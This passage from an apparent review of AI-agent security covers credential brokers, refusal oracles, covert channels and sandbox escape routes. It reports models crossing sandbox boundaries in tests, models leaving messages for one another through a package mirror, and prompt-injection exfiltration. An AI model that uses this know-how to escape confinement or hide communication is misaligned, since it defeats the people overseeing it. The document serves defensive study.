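For SSH, CapSeal runs commands itself instead of signing. Each SSH capability specifies the host and its key, the user, how the command must begin, the number of arguments and the maximum output length. Jin and colleagues were particularly concerned about forwarding, and argue that restrictions on it are hard to enforce because the service must track where each request came from. OpenSSH's experience partly supports them, since its developers reliably limited the destination but not the path. Developers whose existing tools rely on forwarding have to change them.

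Checking only a field's form has the same weakness here as in the agent frameworks, so for payments CapSeal's approach would need a rule about which values are allowed, such as a list of approved accounts like ScopeGate's.

The guarantees also assume that the broker, policy engine, secret store and audit system all work correctly, and that the operating system keeps processes apart and correctly identifies the process at the other end of a local connection. The attacker must not have administrator rights on the machine, because an administrator could read the broker's memory or replace its program. Jin and colleagues also exclude side channels below the level of the messages the broker handles, such as information that leaks through the hardware.

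Tests of CapSeal support the claim that it keeps credentials secret better than the claim that it prevents their misuse. When prompts tried to make the agent reveal a web service's key, CapSeal never leaked it, while both comparison systems, which gave the agent its secrets directly, leaked it in every trial. None of the three systems leaked a key in the SSH tests. None allowed unauthorized use of a credential over the web or SSH either, so these tests provide no evidence that CapSeal prevents misuse the other systems would allow. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 to an SSH command, so speed is not much of an argument against the design.

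### The Corvic study

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic tested the company's vault from inside the environment where an agent's code runs. They decided in advance what a secure result would be for each of 16 checks, and all 16 results matched.

One experiment used a connector for GitHub. A request that contained no credential succeeded, which showed that the vault had added one. In the other experiment, the code could not find the secret in its 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs usually store credentials. The researchers also sent requests to three services that send back whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. They tried the addresses where programs on rented servers can often get credentials, but those requests timed out. The successful GitHub request matters for interpreting the other results, because a sandbox with no network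 connection would also have leaked nothing.

The other experiment used a connector for FRED, a source of economic data. Its authenticated request failed because the connector was set up to put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues counted this as a functional failure, separate from the 16 security checks. Keeping every secret in one place doesn't ensure that each connector is set up correctly.

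The result is good evidence for a narrow claim. The vendor's researchers chose the checks and ran them in a single configuration. They did not test redirected requests or an attacker who controls the connector's destination, and they did not verify how the vault encrypts secrets or whether its logs are complete. None of the 16 checks tested whether an agent could do harm through a connector it was allowed to use.

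On that question, the study offers expert ratings. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after the use of a vault, multiplying two ratings on scales from 1 to 5:

| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Secret found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
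| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |

These numbers are the researchers' judgments, not measurements or probabilities. A fall from 20 to 15 can mean only that one rating dropped from 4 to 3. The reasoning behind the pattern is still sound. A vault removes the copies of a secret, but a token that permits writing still does so when the vault sends it, so R stays the same. Kenney and colleagues conclude that a vault is "necessary rather than sufficient" and that deployments still need narrow privileges, fixed rules for each action and human approval.

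### Whether a broker only moves the problem

The secret still exists, and a broker puts many secrets in one place, where a single break-in can expose them all. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their credentials. Kodathala concedes that an attacker who fully compromises the gateway's machine defeats aiAuthZ. *Agent Authenticator* adds that the secrets in a vault are usually still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who steals them. The agent can also still use every right the broker will exercise for it.

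A broker still changes what the owner can do about the agent's use of those rights. If an agent has a copy of a key, the owner may have no record of how often it uses the key or from where, whereas a broker can count every use. CapSeal and aiAuthZ record their decisions in a log designed to reveal later alterations. Each entry in aiAuthZ's log includes a hash of the previous one, but detecting a rewrite of the whole log requires a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere.

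The owner can also limit how a secret is used. Kodathala tested aiAuthZ's rules, which allowed payments only to known recipients, on simulated banking tasks with two models. The rules blocked all seven calls that planted instructions had led the models to make. They also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Hiding the credential did not contribute to these blocks, which came from the list of recipients.

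Finally, the owner can revoke access without replacing the secret everywhere else it is used. In *Delegation Without Trust*, revoking a token also invalidates any tokens that agents further down the chain derived from it. Revocation stops future calls but can't recover a payment or a deleted file.

These advantages hold only if the agent has no other route to the service. Kodathala found that when two agent systems kept their own tools for commands, files and the web, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. A broker helps because the other tools have no credential, so a service that requires one will reject their requests.

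Counting and limiting also have to cover the right events. aiAuthZ's rate limits ignore refused calls so that an attacker can't use up a quota with requests that were bound to fail. The limits therefore don't cap how many refused requests an agent can send, and the gateway returns a specific reason for each refusal.

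## What refusals and error messages disclose

A gateway's refusal is itself an answer that the agent can learn from. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. A random four-digit PIN holds log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

Most yes-or-no answers give much less than a bit. If the answer is yes with probability p, the caller learns on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

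bits, which equals 1 only when yes and no are equally likely. A guess at a complete PIN is right once in 10,000 times, so its answer gives about 0.0015 bits on average, and a caller who can only guess complete PINs needs about 5,000 attempts. A caller who can ask better questions might need only 14, even though each answer is still a yes or a no.

### PIN checks that let the caller change the question

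Bond and Zieliński (2003), in *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking*, found that many bank security modules let the calling program supply a decimalisation table with each request, because nobody considered the table sensitive. The table is used in IBM's method, which derives a PIN from the first four characters of the encrypted account number. Those characters can include the letters A to F, which cash machines have no keys for, so the table converts each of the 16 possible characters to a digit.

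The table determined what the module's answer meant, though it was not secret. A yes confirmed a single PIN when the table was genuine, but with an altered table it could show that the PIN belonged to a large group, and a caller who chose the groups well got nearly a full bit from each answer. Bond and Zieliński's method found a PIN in 24 guesses at most and 15 on average, close to the minimum possible average of about 13.3. Bond and Zieliński estimated that a dishonest bank programmer could learn about 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, compared with about 24 by ordinary guessing.

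The simplest repair is for the module to accept only the standard table, but some banks used their own. For those banks, checking that the table still produces the full range of digits would stop two of the three versions of the attack, but not the third, which made only small changes to a genuine table. Bond and Zieliński concluded that full security required cryptographically protecting the tables so that a module would accept only authorized ones. For the long term, they preferred random PINs stored in an encrypted database, which need no table. All these repairs keep the yes-or-no answer and limit the caller's control over the table.

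A module can also leak part of a PIN through a check that doesn't test whether the PIN is correct. Krhovják and Cvrček's *Attacks On And With API* describes commands that decrypt a PIN and use an account number supplied by the caller to extract its digits. If an extracted digit is not between 0 and 9, the module reports an error. Because the result depended on both the PIN and the account number, the pattern of errors reduced the possible PINs from 10,000 to 400, a loss of about 4.6 bits. Combined with another command that converts between PIN formats, it left only 16. Programmers add range checks like this to catch damaged data, and this one worked correctly. It leaked information because the module ran it on a secret, with input the caller controlled, and reported the result.

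### Padding errors in cryptographic devices

Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that a one-bit error message could be enough to decrypt a secret message. Before encrypting a short message with RSA, the sender's software pads it to a standard length, and the padding begins with two fixed bytes. The receiver decrypts the message and checks the padding. Many systems returned an error if the padding was wrong.

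An attacker who sent a made-up ciphertext could not read its decryption, but could tell from whether an error came back if the decryption, treated as a number, fell within a certain narrow range. RSA's arithmetic also allowed the attacker to construct ciphertexts whose decryptions were related to the target message. Each accepted ciphertext narrowed the possibilities for that message until only one remained.

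Bleichenbacher's attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries in tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys. If each answer had revealed one full bit, about 1,000 queries would have been enough for the longer key. The attack needed far more because very few ciphertexts happened to have valid padding, so nearly every answer was a refusal the caller already expected.

The number of calls needed fell as methods improved. *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (Bardou, Focardi and colleagues, 2012) reduced the median for a 1,024-bit key from 163,000 calls to 14,500, and the mean from 215,000 to 49,000. The way certain devices checked padding lowered the median further, to 3,800, and the mean to 9,400. The affected products included security tokens, smartcards and Estonia's electronic identity card. They leaked through the command that imports an encrypted key, because its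 error messages revealed whether the padding was correct. A designer who used the 1998 figures to set a limit of 100,000 calls per key would have had no real protection by 2012. A limit is more reliable if it is based on the size of the secret and the number of possible answers, which better methods cannot change.

Bleichenbacher recommended checking a message's integrity immediately after decrypting it, or preferably before, and returning the same alert for every kind of failure. If a server rejects bad padding at once but verifies a signature when the padding is good, the delay reveals that the padding was good, even if the alerts are identical. Hal Finney tested three servers for Bleichenbacher. One checked only the padding, another made more checks but returned different alerts for different failures, and the third revealed nothing through its alerts.

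In their accompanying FAQ, Bardou, Focardi and colleagues recommend making a padding method with a security proof, such as OAEP (optimal asymmetric encryption padding), the only one the device offers. If the old method remains available, the caller can select it.

OAEP can also leak if the software that implements it returns revealing error messages. Manger described an attack on the standard version that recovers a message in slightly more than log₂ n queries, where n is the RSA modulus. For a 1,024-bit key, this is just over 1,000 queries, close to the limit of one bit per answer. OAEP could leak hundreds of times faster than the method it replaced because each error message divided the remaining possibilities more evenly. A security proof for a padding method does not cover leaks through error messages that the proof leaves out.

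### Chinaei's account of leakage through denials

A tool gateway's refusals can disclose facts about its policy or about the things the policy protects. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how such a fact could leave an agent system. Planted text leads an agent to try to read a protected file, and the gateway refuses. If the message is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists. It then sends an email that mentions the file. A system that tracks only the data an agent has read does not flag this email, because the agent never read the file.

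Chinaei calls this causality laundering and defines it by four conditions:

1. The gateway denies an action.
2. A later action has an observable effect, such as sending data to someone outside.
3. No data from successful tool calls connects the denied action to the later one.
4. The later action would have been different if the agent had not attempted the denied one, or had not observed the denial.

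Condition 3 explains why ordinary data tracking misses the leak. Condition 4 is hard to test because the influence passes through the language model, where the gateway cannot observe it. One denial may disclose little, but n yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possible arrangements of permissions.

Chinaei's system, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of each session, with a node for each tool call, each item of returned data and, where useful, each field within an item. Edges link each call to the data it produced, and that data to any later call that used it. According to Chinaei, earlier systems leave denied calls out of such graphs because those calls return no data. ARM gives each denied call a node and draws a "counterfactual" edge from it to the next call the agent makes. Before allowing a call, ARM checks whether a path through one of these edges leads to it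 from a denied call, and refuses the call if so.

### Three scenarios and a rule based on time

Chinaei compared ARM with a simpler system that checks only whether a value in a call appears somewhere in the agent's earlier calls. The comparison used three scenarios:

- The gateway denies an attempt to read a protected file, and the agent then sends an email stating that the file exists.
- An email from an untrusted source asks for a transfer of 50,000 dollars. A formatting tool rewrites the text, and the agent sends it to the finance department.
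- A contact record contains a trusted name and an untrusted email address, and the agent sends a message to that address.

In all three cases, the simpler system allowed the final action and ARM refused it, taking less than a millisecond. Only the file scenario involves a denial. Chinaei designed each scenario to isolate one kind of connection that the simpler system could not represent, so the results show that the graph can represent these connections. Chinaei did not measure how often agents leak information in this way or how often ARM would refuse legitimate calls.

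The refusal in the file scenario also discloses less than the story suggests. ARM denies the read because the path matches a list of sensitive locations, so it would return the same refusal if the file did not exist. The agent learns that a rule covers the path, which may be useful to an attacker, but nothing about what is on the disk. More generally, a refusal discloses nothing about a protected fact if the gateway would give the same answer whatever the fact was. A gateway can often achieve this by applying its rules to the request before looking up the protected item, which takes less work than tracking the consequences of a leak.

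ARM's rule for denials depends only on the order of calls. It treats the next call as influenced by the denial, whatever that call contains, so it can refuse a harmless call and miss information that emerges several steps later. Taken literally, the published procedure could also let a single refusal block the rest of the session, because a call refused for following a denial becomes another denied call, which ARM then links to the next one. Chinaei suggests adjustable time windows as one possible refinement. An operator could also apply the rule only to tools that send or change something.

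Chinaei does not claim that ARM stops every indirect flow of information. For example, ARM does not cover what an agent could learn or signal through timing. Chinaei considers complete tracking impractical because nobody can follow a language model's internal reasoning. Butler Lampson described leaks of this kind in 1973 and called them covert channels.

### The case for telling the agent why

ARM treats the call after a refusal as suspect, but an honest agent often uses that call to correct a mistake. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to explain a refusal. LEANGUARD is a gateway whose rules are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In one version, the refusal message stated only that the call had not run. In the other, it also listed the rules the call had broken and included a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.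 Five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, worked on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company.

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

An agent counted as recovering if it met the missing requirement, for example by looking up the customer's details, and then repeated the call successfully. The improvement in the recovery rate was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the gain in completed tasks was not (p = 0.13). Without a gateway, the models completed 72.7% of tasks. Bare refusals lowered that rate significantly, whereas refusals with reasons did not. Explanations may therefore restore some of the usefulness lost by adding a gateway, but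 the experiment was too small to establish this.

Four of the five models completed more tasks when refusals included reasons, while the largest fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Chance probably explains much of that fall, because in 35 of the 43 tasks the largest model solved only with bare refusals, it had received no refusal at all in the version with reasons. The clearest benefit of giving reasons was less repetition. One of the smaller models made about 1.9 attempts at each denied action after bare refusals, and 1.4 after refusals with reasons. Fewer pointless retries in the log also make it easier for the operator to notice a deliberate search.

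In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present a gateway called FORGE that also returns structured reasons. They tested it on a group of agents that assess the side effects of medicines. The policy requires an agent to get a supervisor's approval before it queries a US government database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With FORGE in place, the gateway blocked 40 queries, and the agents used the feedback to request approval and try again. The system reached the correct conclusion in all 15 trials with and without FORGE. The extra steps increased the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

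FORGE also improved results in customer service. On airline tasks where it blocked at least one action, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher than without a gateway, and on retail tasks it was 8 points higher. Palumbo and colleagues did not test FORGE with bare refusals, so this comparison does not show what the explanations contributed. Blocking a wrong booking may help an agent finish a task even without an explanation.

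### What reasons add to a refusal

Neither study measured what the reasons disclosed. LEANGUARD's policies for the three businesses contain 45 rules, so a refusal that names one of them can disclose up to about 5.5 bits (log₂ 45), and more if it names several. Much of this disclosure is harmless. For example, a FORGE message saying that an agent needs a supervisor's approval discloses a procedure the designer wants the agent to follow.

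Other reasons for refusal depend on facts about someone else. In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, 268 of the stopped calls concerned something that did not belong to the customer, such as another person's order. If a gateway returns "not your order" for another person's order and "no such order" for an invented number, it reveals which order numbers are real. Using the same message for both would prevent this, and the gateway could still report a missing confirmation to the agent.

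Suggestions can disclose even more. Sankar and colleagues also describe a search for an acceptable version of a refused call. In their example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the agent proposes to spend 70 more, and the search corrects the amount to 40, the exact balance. This does no harm if the budget belongs to the agent's own user, but if several departments share it, one department can learn from the suggestion how much the others have spent. In the experiment, the search ran only after the tasks ended, so the agents never received its suggestions.

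### Forty rounds against a fixed list

Reasons for a refusal are most dangerous if they help a hostile agent find a harmful request that the gateway accepts. Mellafe Zuvic tested this with ScopeGate, the gateway that compares arguments with lists of approved values. A language model, GLM-5.2, played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and the remaining two produced legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed. The test was small and used a single attacker, and Mellafe Zuvic does not present it as proof that no bypass exists.

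The design gives a better reason for confidence than the count does. Let A be the set of requests that the gateway accepts, and let H be the set of requests that would give the agent the withheld power. Refusals help an agent work out what is in A. But if

A ∩ H = ∅

then even a complete description of A contains no request that is harmful by itself. Suppose the policy allows payouts only to the merchant's own account. An agent that learns this rule in full can still pay only that account, as the operator intended. The attacker would have to change the list, which has to stay out of any model's reach.

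A learned classifier, a program that judges requests by generalising from examples, will usually accept some harmful requests by mistake, so A and H overlap. Its designers don't know exactly where. Each answer gives a caller some information about the boundary, and a detailed reason or a numerical score gives more. An operator therefore has good reason to limit the number and detail of the classifier's answers, although this only slows a search for the overlap and does not remove it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of open design is that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Unlike a fixed list, a classifier with unknown errors cannot meet that standard.

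A fixed list can still leak information if its entries are confidential. A list of approved recipients might include a company that the operator secretly plans to buy, and approving that name would reveal a connection. The argument also covers only single requests and the fields that the list controls.

### Uniform refusals, query limits and escalation

If a gateway's answers could disclose something harmful, its designer can put less information in each refusal, limit how many refusals the agent receives, or have a person make some of the decisions.

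| Measure | What it reduces | What the agent can still learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform refusals | The information in each refusal | Whether the gateway accepted the call, and anything the response time gives away | Honest agents cannot tell what to correct |
| Query limits | The number of answers | As much as the permitted answers can hold | Honest agents may run out of attempts |
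| Escalation to a person | The decisions the agent can test automatically | The person's decision | Delay and staff time |

**Uniform refusals** use the same message for every cause, and preferably take the same time. The agent can still tell a refusal from an acceptance, so they would not have stopped Bond and Zieliński's method, which needed only a yes or a no. They can also lower task completion, as bare refusals did in LEANGUARD's results.

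Denying a call silently may have no benefit over giving a generic refusal message. *MetaPermit* (2026), a study of an access-control system for agents, compared different refusals in 70 attack cases. Attacks succeeded in none of the cases with a generic message and in two with silent denial, a difference too small to mean much. Agents that received no message also tried more calls afterwards, 5.3 on average compared with 4.3. Detailed feedback helped agents finish the user's task without weakening security.

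A sensible compromise is to make refusals uniform only where the cause depends on a protected fact. The gateway can return the same message for "does not exist" and "belongs to someone else", but still tell the agent when a field or approval is missing. It can also write the full reason to an operator log that the agent cannot read.

Query limits restrict how much information an agent can extract in total. Uniform refusals lower that total further by reducing the number of possible answers, so the two work well together. ARM allows 100 calls to each tool in a session, a limit that Chinaei intended for runaway agents. A hundred yes-or-no answers could in principle reveal 100 bits, far more than a PIN contains, so a limit that protects a small secret has to be much lower.

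What the limit counts matters as much as its size. Bond and Zieliński point out that an alarm for three consecutive failures does not limit the total number of wrong guesses, because the customer's own correct entries reset the count. The rate limits in Kodathala's aiAuthZ ignore refused calls, so they do not limit what refusals disclose. A separate quota for refusals would limit these disclosures without using up the quota for accepted calls. Someone who planted text could still exhaust the refusal quota, so the operator has to decide whether the agent should then stop or continue with fewer tools.

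LEANGUARD's figures give a rough idea of how low such a quota could be. The five models worked through 1,390 simulated tasks in each version and averaged about 0.7 blocked calls per task with bare refusals and 0.5 with reasons. A limit of five or ten refusals would probably not affect most of these tasks. The smallest model averaged about 1.5 with bare refusals, so a weaker agent needs a higher limit. Explanations can make a strict limit easier to work within, since an agent that knows what went wrong uses fewer attempts.

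**Escalation** sends a refused or doubtful call to a person, who can ask what the user wanted and consider evidence that the rules leave out. It suits cases where the missing element is a human decision. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped across both versions, 338 were changes that the customer had not confirmed, and the correct next step was to ask the customer. Sending every refusal to staff would take much more work. At LEANGUARD's refusal rate when it gives reasons, a reviewer would have one case for every two tasks, and a reviewer who sees mostly honest mistakes may start to approve requests without reading them carefully.

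The gateway also has to limit how the agent can use a person's confirmation. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the state of the records at that moment, and the agent can use it only once. Without these restrictions, an agent could get approval for a small refund and use it for a larger one.

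## Sandboxes and the services left within reach

Limits on a gateway's actions and answers matter only if the agent can't get around them through another service. A sandbox is meant to prevent this by blocking every other route. But an agent that can reach nothing can do little work, so operators leave a few services reachable, and each may have permissions that the agent lacks.

### Lampson's confinement problem

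In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can keep the program away from other files, but it may still pass the data to the program's owner. Confining the program means ensuring that it cannot send information to anyone except its caller. The program doesn't have to keep working under confinement, and it may get stuck if it tries to leak information.

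Lampson proposed a transitivity rule, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Trusting a program here means believing that it will neither leak the data nor help a confined caller to leak it. Lampson rejected total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, as "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak data, and programs depend on the operating system for input, output and memory.

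Under this rule, a service that an agent can call from its sandbox must either be as confined as the agent or be trustworthy enough not to let the agent escape.

Lampson sorted leaks into three groups. Some use storage, such as a file that the confined program writes and another program reads later. Others use legitimate channels, which exist to carry information. For example, a program's owner has to receive a bill, and the amount can encode a few bits of the customer's data. Lampson reserved the name "covert channels" for the third group, which uses things that nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

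Later usage counts both storage and timing channels as covert. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *covert storage channel* as a feature that lets one party signal to another by writing to a location that the other later reads. In its definition of a *covert timing channel*, the sender varies its use of a shared resource, and the receiver observes the change in response time. Two agents that can create folders on the same server have a storage channel, even if neither can read the other's files. If they share only a processor, one can signal by keeping it busy or leaving it idle.

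Noise does not close such a channel. Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding gets information through reliably as long as the sender's effect on the system is not zero, though perhaps very slowly. The time needed to send a secret of n bits through a channel that carries c bits per second is

t = n / c

A channel that carries one bit per second can leak a 128-bit key in about two minutes, but would need about 250 years to leak a gigabyte of customer records. Limiting a channel's capacity, which Lampson suggested as an easier alternative to closing it, therefore protects large collections of data much better than it protects keys. This is a further reason to keep keys outside the sandbox, as credential brokers do.

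Closing timing channels completely hurts performance. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson, in which he concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the remaining covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Standard practice still reflects that penalty. A control in NIST's security catalogue, reproduced as CSF Tools' *SC-31*, calls for organisations to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, but none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes it.

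Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the customer determines everything the confined program puts into a channel. When the channel was the bill, for example, the customer could calculate it in advance from published prices, and the program's owner could refuse the job. An operator can apply the same principle to an agent by fixing its list of software packages before it starts. If the agent instead chooses among a million packages, each request can carry up to log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, to anyone who can read the request log.

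Lampson was concerned only with leaks of information. An agent's sandbox also has to prevent actions. A channel's capacity matters much less for actions than the rights of the service at the other end, because a request to delete a server may be only a few bytes long.

### Four services that often remain reachable

A coding agent usually has to download software and contact a few outside services, and the machine it runs on has its own services. Four kinds of services often remain within the agent's reach, by design or by oversight.

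| Service | Right it holds that the agent lacks | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | Connecting to the internet | A list of permitted domains, and checks on the requests sent to them |
| Package source | Downloading from public repositories and storing files | Read-only access to packages that someone else has selected |
| Management interface | Starting and controlling other containers, often with full control of the machine | No access from the sandbox, and authentication for everyone else |
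| Cloud metadata service | Issuing temporary credentials for the machine's role | Blocking or disabling it, and giving the role few rights |

**The network proxy** is the service that operators most often leave reachable on purpose. In its deployment guidance, Anthropic recommends giving a hardened sandbox no direct network connection and running a proxy outside it that permits only listed domains and logs all traffic. The proxy in Anthropic's lightweight sandbox software relies by default on the host name the client supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may reach unlisted hosts. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic gives a stronger guarantee.

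Checking an agent's destination, even perfectly, doesn't control what the agent does there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs an agent's code in a virtual machine. The agent's environment needed to reach Anthropic's own service, so the proxy allowed that domain. An outside report showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to someone else's account on the same service, even though the sandbox, in Anthropic's words, "worked perfectly."

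Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but a list of domains D permits everything in

⋃ F(d), for all d in D

where F(d) is the set of functions the agent can use at domain d. One added domain brings in all of its functions, and the set can grow without any change to the list whenever the domain's owner adds a feature. Anthropic's repair was a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to its service only if the request carries that machine's own session token. The check has to be there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request. Anthropic also notes that its virtual machines and other widely used isolation software had held up, and that the part that failed was the proxy it had written itself.

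A package source inside a company keeps copies of public software so that sandboxed programs can install it. It often has its own internet connection to fetch those copies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in sandboxes without internet access used such a service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that JFrog, which makes the package source software, had fixed the flaw that let the models reach the internet.

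The messages used a storage channel. The service provided the internet access by using its own rights on the models' behalf, as Hardy's compiler had used its licence. The service was neither confined nor trustworthy in Lampson's sense, so the arrangement broke the transitivity rule. Read-only access would close the storage channel. To remove the route to the internet, an operator can have a separate process fetch approved packages in advance and cut off internet access for the copy that agents can reach. Agents then have to wait when they need a package that nobody anticipated.

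**A management interface** controls the sandboxes. Many sandboxes are containers, which separate programs from one another but share the host machine's operating-system kernel. Docker, whose software runs many of these containers, says the background program that manages them needs root privileges, meaning full control of the machine, unless the operator chooses a mode that avoids this. Docker therefore advises that only trusted users should control that program. For remote access, it describes using SSH or an encrypted web connection that requires a client certificate. These measures restrict who can connect but do little to limit what a caller can do once connected, so an agent's sandbox should have no route to the interface.

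**A cloud metadata service** gives programs on a rented server information about that server. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* explains that Amazon's version also supplies temporary credentials, so developers do not have to store long-lived ones on the machine. An agent that can reach the service may get credentials that nobody put in its sandbox.

Version 2 of the service requires a program to get a session token and include it in later calls. This helps when an attacker can only make another program on the server send simple requests. It helps much less against an agent that runs its own code there, because that code can request a token too. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* describes how to disable the service so that no code on the machine can use it. Operators can also limit how many network hops the response carrying the token may travel.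 A limit of one hop can keep the token from reaching containers behind an additional hop, but AWS warns that it can cause problems for containers that need the service.

AWS recommends stopping applications in containers from using the host machine's role. If the containers share the host's network, operators cannot do this by blocking the metadata service, because AWS's own management software needs it. In that case, the remaining protection is to give the role very few rights.

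### A gateway governs only the calls routed through it

A gateway controls access to an outside resource only if every path from the agent to the resource passes through the gateway. Registering the gateway as one of the agent's tools does not ensure this. For example, models bypassed aiAuthZ by using their built-in tools.

Kodathala ranks three remedies by strength. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. A locked network exit is stronger. It gives the agent no access to the host's files and puts it on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, so built-in tools may still run but cannot bypass the gateway. Kodathala considers a credential broker the strongest remedy. This is true for services that require a credential, but many websites accept anonymous requests, and for those the locked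 exit is stronger.

The network has to enforce proxy use, because programs can ignore a proxy setting. Anthropic notes that most common tools follow such settings but that some connect directly. Those direct connections fail if the container has no network interface and its only link to the outside is a socket connected to the proxy.

Blocking an agent's outgoing requests also works regardless of why the agent makes them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instructions that included sending credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that it could not expect defences in the model to catch this, because the instructions came from the user. Blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach would have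 prevented the leak.

However, restricting the agent's own connections does not restrict connections made by services it can call. In OpenAI's case, checking which machines the sandbox could contact would have found the package source but not the path through it, so a designer also has to list what each reachable service can contact. Tools that run outside the sandbox create similar paths. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine's network rules do not apply to those servers, and administrators have to decide which ones to permit.

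Strong isolation also hinders defenders. Companies' security software could not inspect what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards do not replace live monitoring.

### Oracle or missing boundary

When an agent escapes a sandbox, the remedy depends on whether a permitted service gave it an ability the sandbox was meant to withhold or the boundary never existed. Cowork's approved domain was an oracle because the proxy correctly accepted a request that had the effect the designers wanted to prevent. Two well-known test incidents happened mainly because boundaries were missing.

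OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) described a security test in which the target failed to start. A model finished the task through a management interface that a misconfiguration had left reachable. OpenAI stated that its infrastructure had remained secure and did not rely on the boundary the model had crossed for security.

The interface behaved like an oracle once the model could reach it, but it was not a gateway with a faulty rule, because nobody had put it there for the model to use. The model had no legitimate use for it, so better rules about which requests to accept would have been the wrong repair.

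In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected the test environments to the internet. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended.

In these incidents the boundary was missing, and the models got out without using an oracle. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a prompt does not restrict a network connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) contrasts the "open path" in its own cases with the vulnerability that OpenAI's models exploited. OpenAI's case does not fit neatly as either a missing boundary or an oracle, because the boundary existed and the models got through it by exploiting a flaw in a permitted service.

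An operator can find missing boundaries before an agent does by trying, from inside the sandbox, to reach things that should be unreachable. Any success is a fault. Anthropic wrote that carefully validating all internet paths beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem. The same test would not reveal an oracle like Cowork's approved domain, because that connection is supposed to succeed.

### Separate research on isolation and access control

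A designer deciding between a stricter sandbox and a stricter gateway has little comparative evidence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers published since 2023 and sorted them into 17 categories. Five papers were about isolation and six about access control, including the one on FORGE. None of the eleven tested its method against one from the other group on a shared benchmark, so they cannot show which approach stops more attacks or whether combining them works better than either alone. Only one of the 39 papers was mainly about controlling outbound network traffic.

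The evaluations also leave out common kinds of failure. One study in the review tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. None of the isolation or access-control papers tested its own defence against those bypasses. Rashidi adds that every enforcement method in the collection assumes a correctly written policy. The o1 and Anthropic incidents both began with configuration errors, which such evaluations would not detect.

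Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, so work that connects the two fields may exist outside the collection. The categories also depend partly on judgement. For example, the review classifies ceLLMate as isolation, although ceLLMate confines browser agents by controlling their web requests, much as a gateway does.

Rashidi proposes testing representative systems of both kinds against the same attacks, and suggests two existing benchmarks. One tests whether agents can escape from containers with known weaknesses, and the other tests whether they will run risky code. For oracles, the comparison would also need cases like Cowork's, in which the sandbox holds and the destination is on the approved list, because a benchmark that counts only escapes would record such a case as a success for the defence.

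## Capability-based designs and what they leave open

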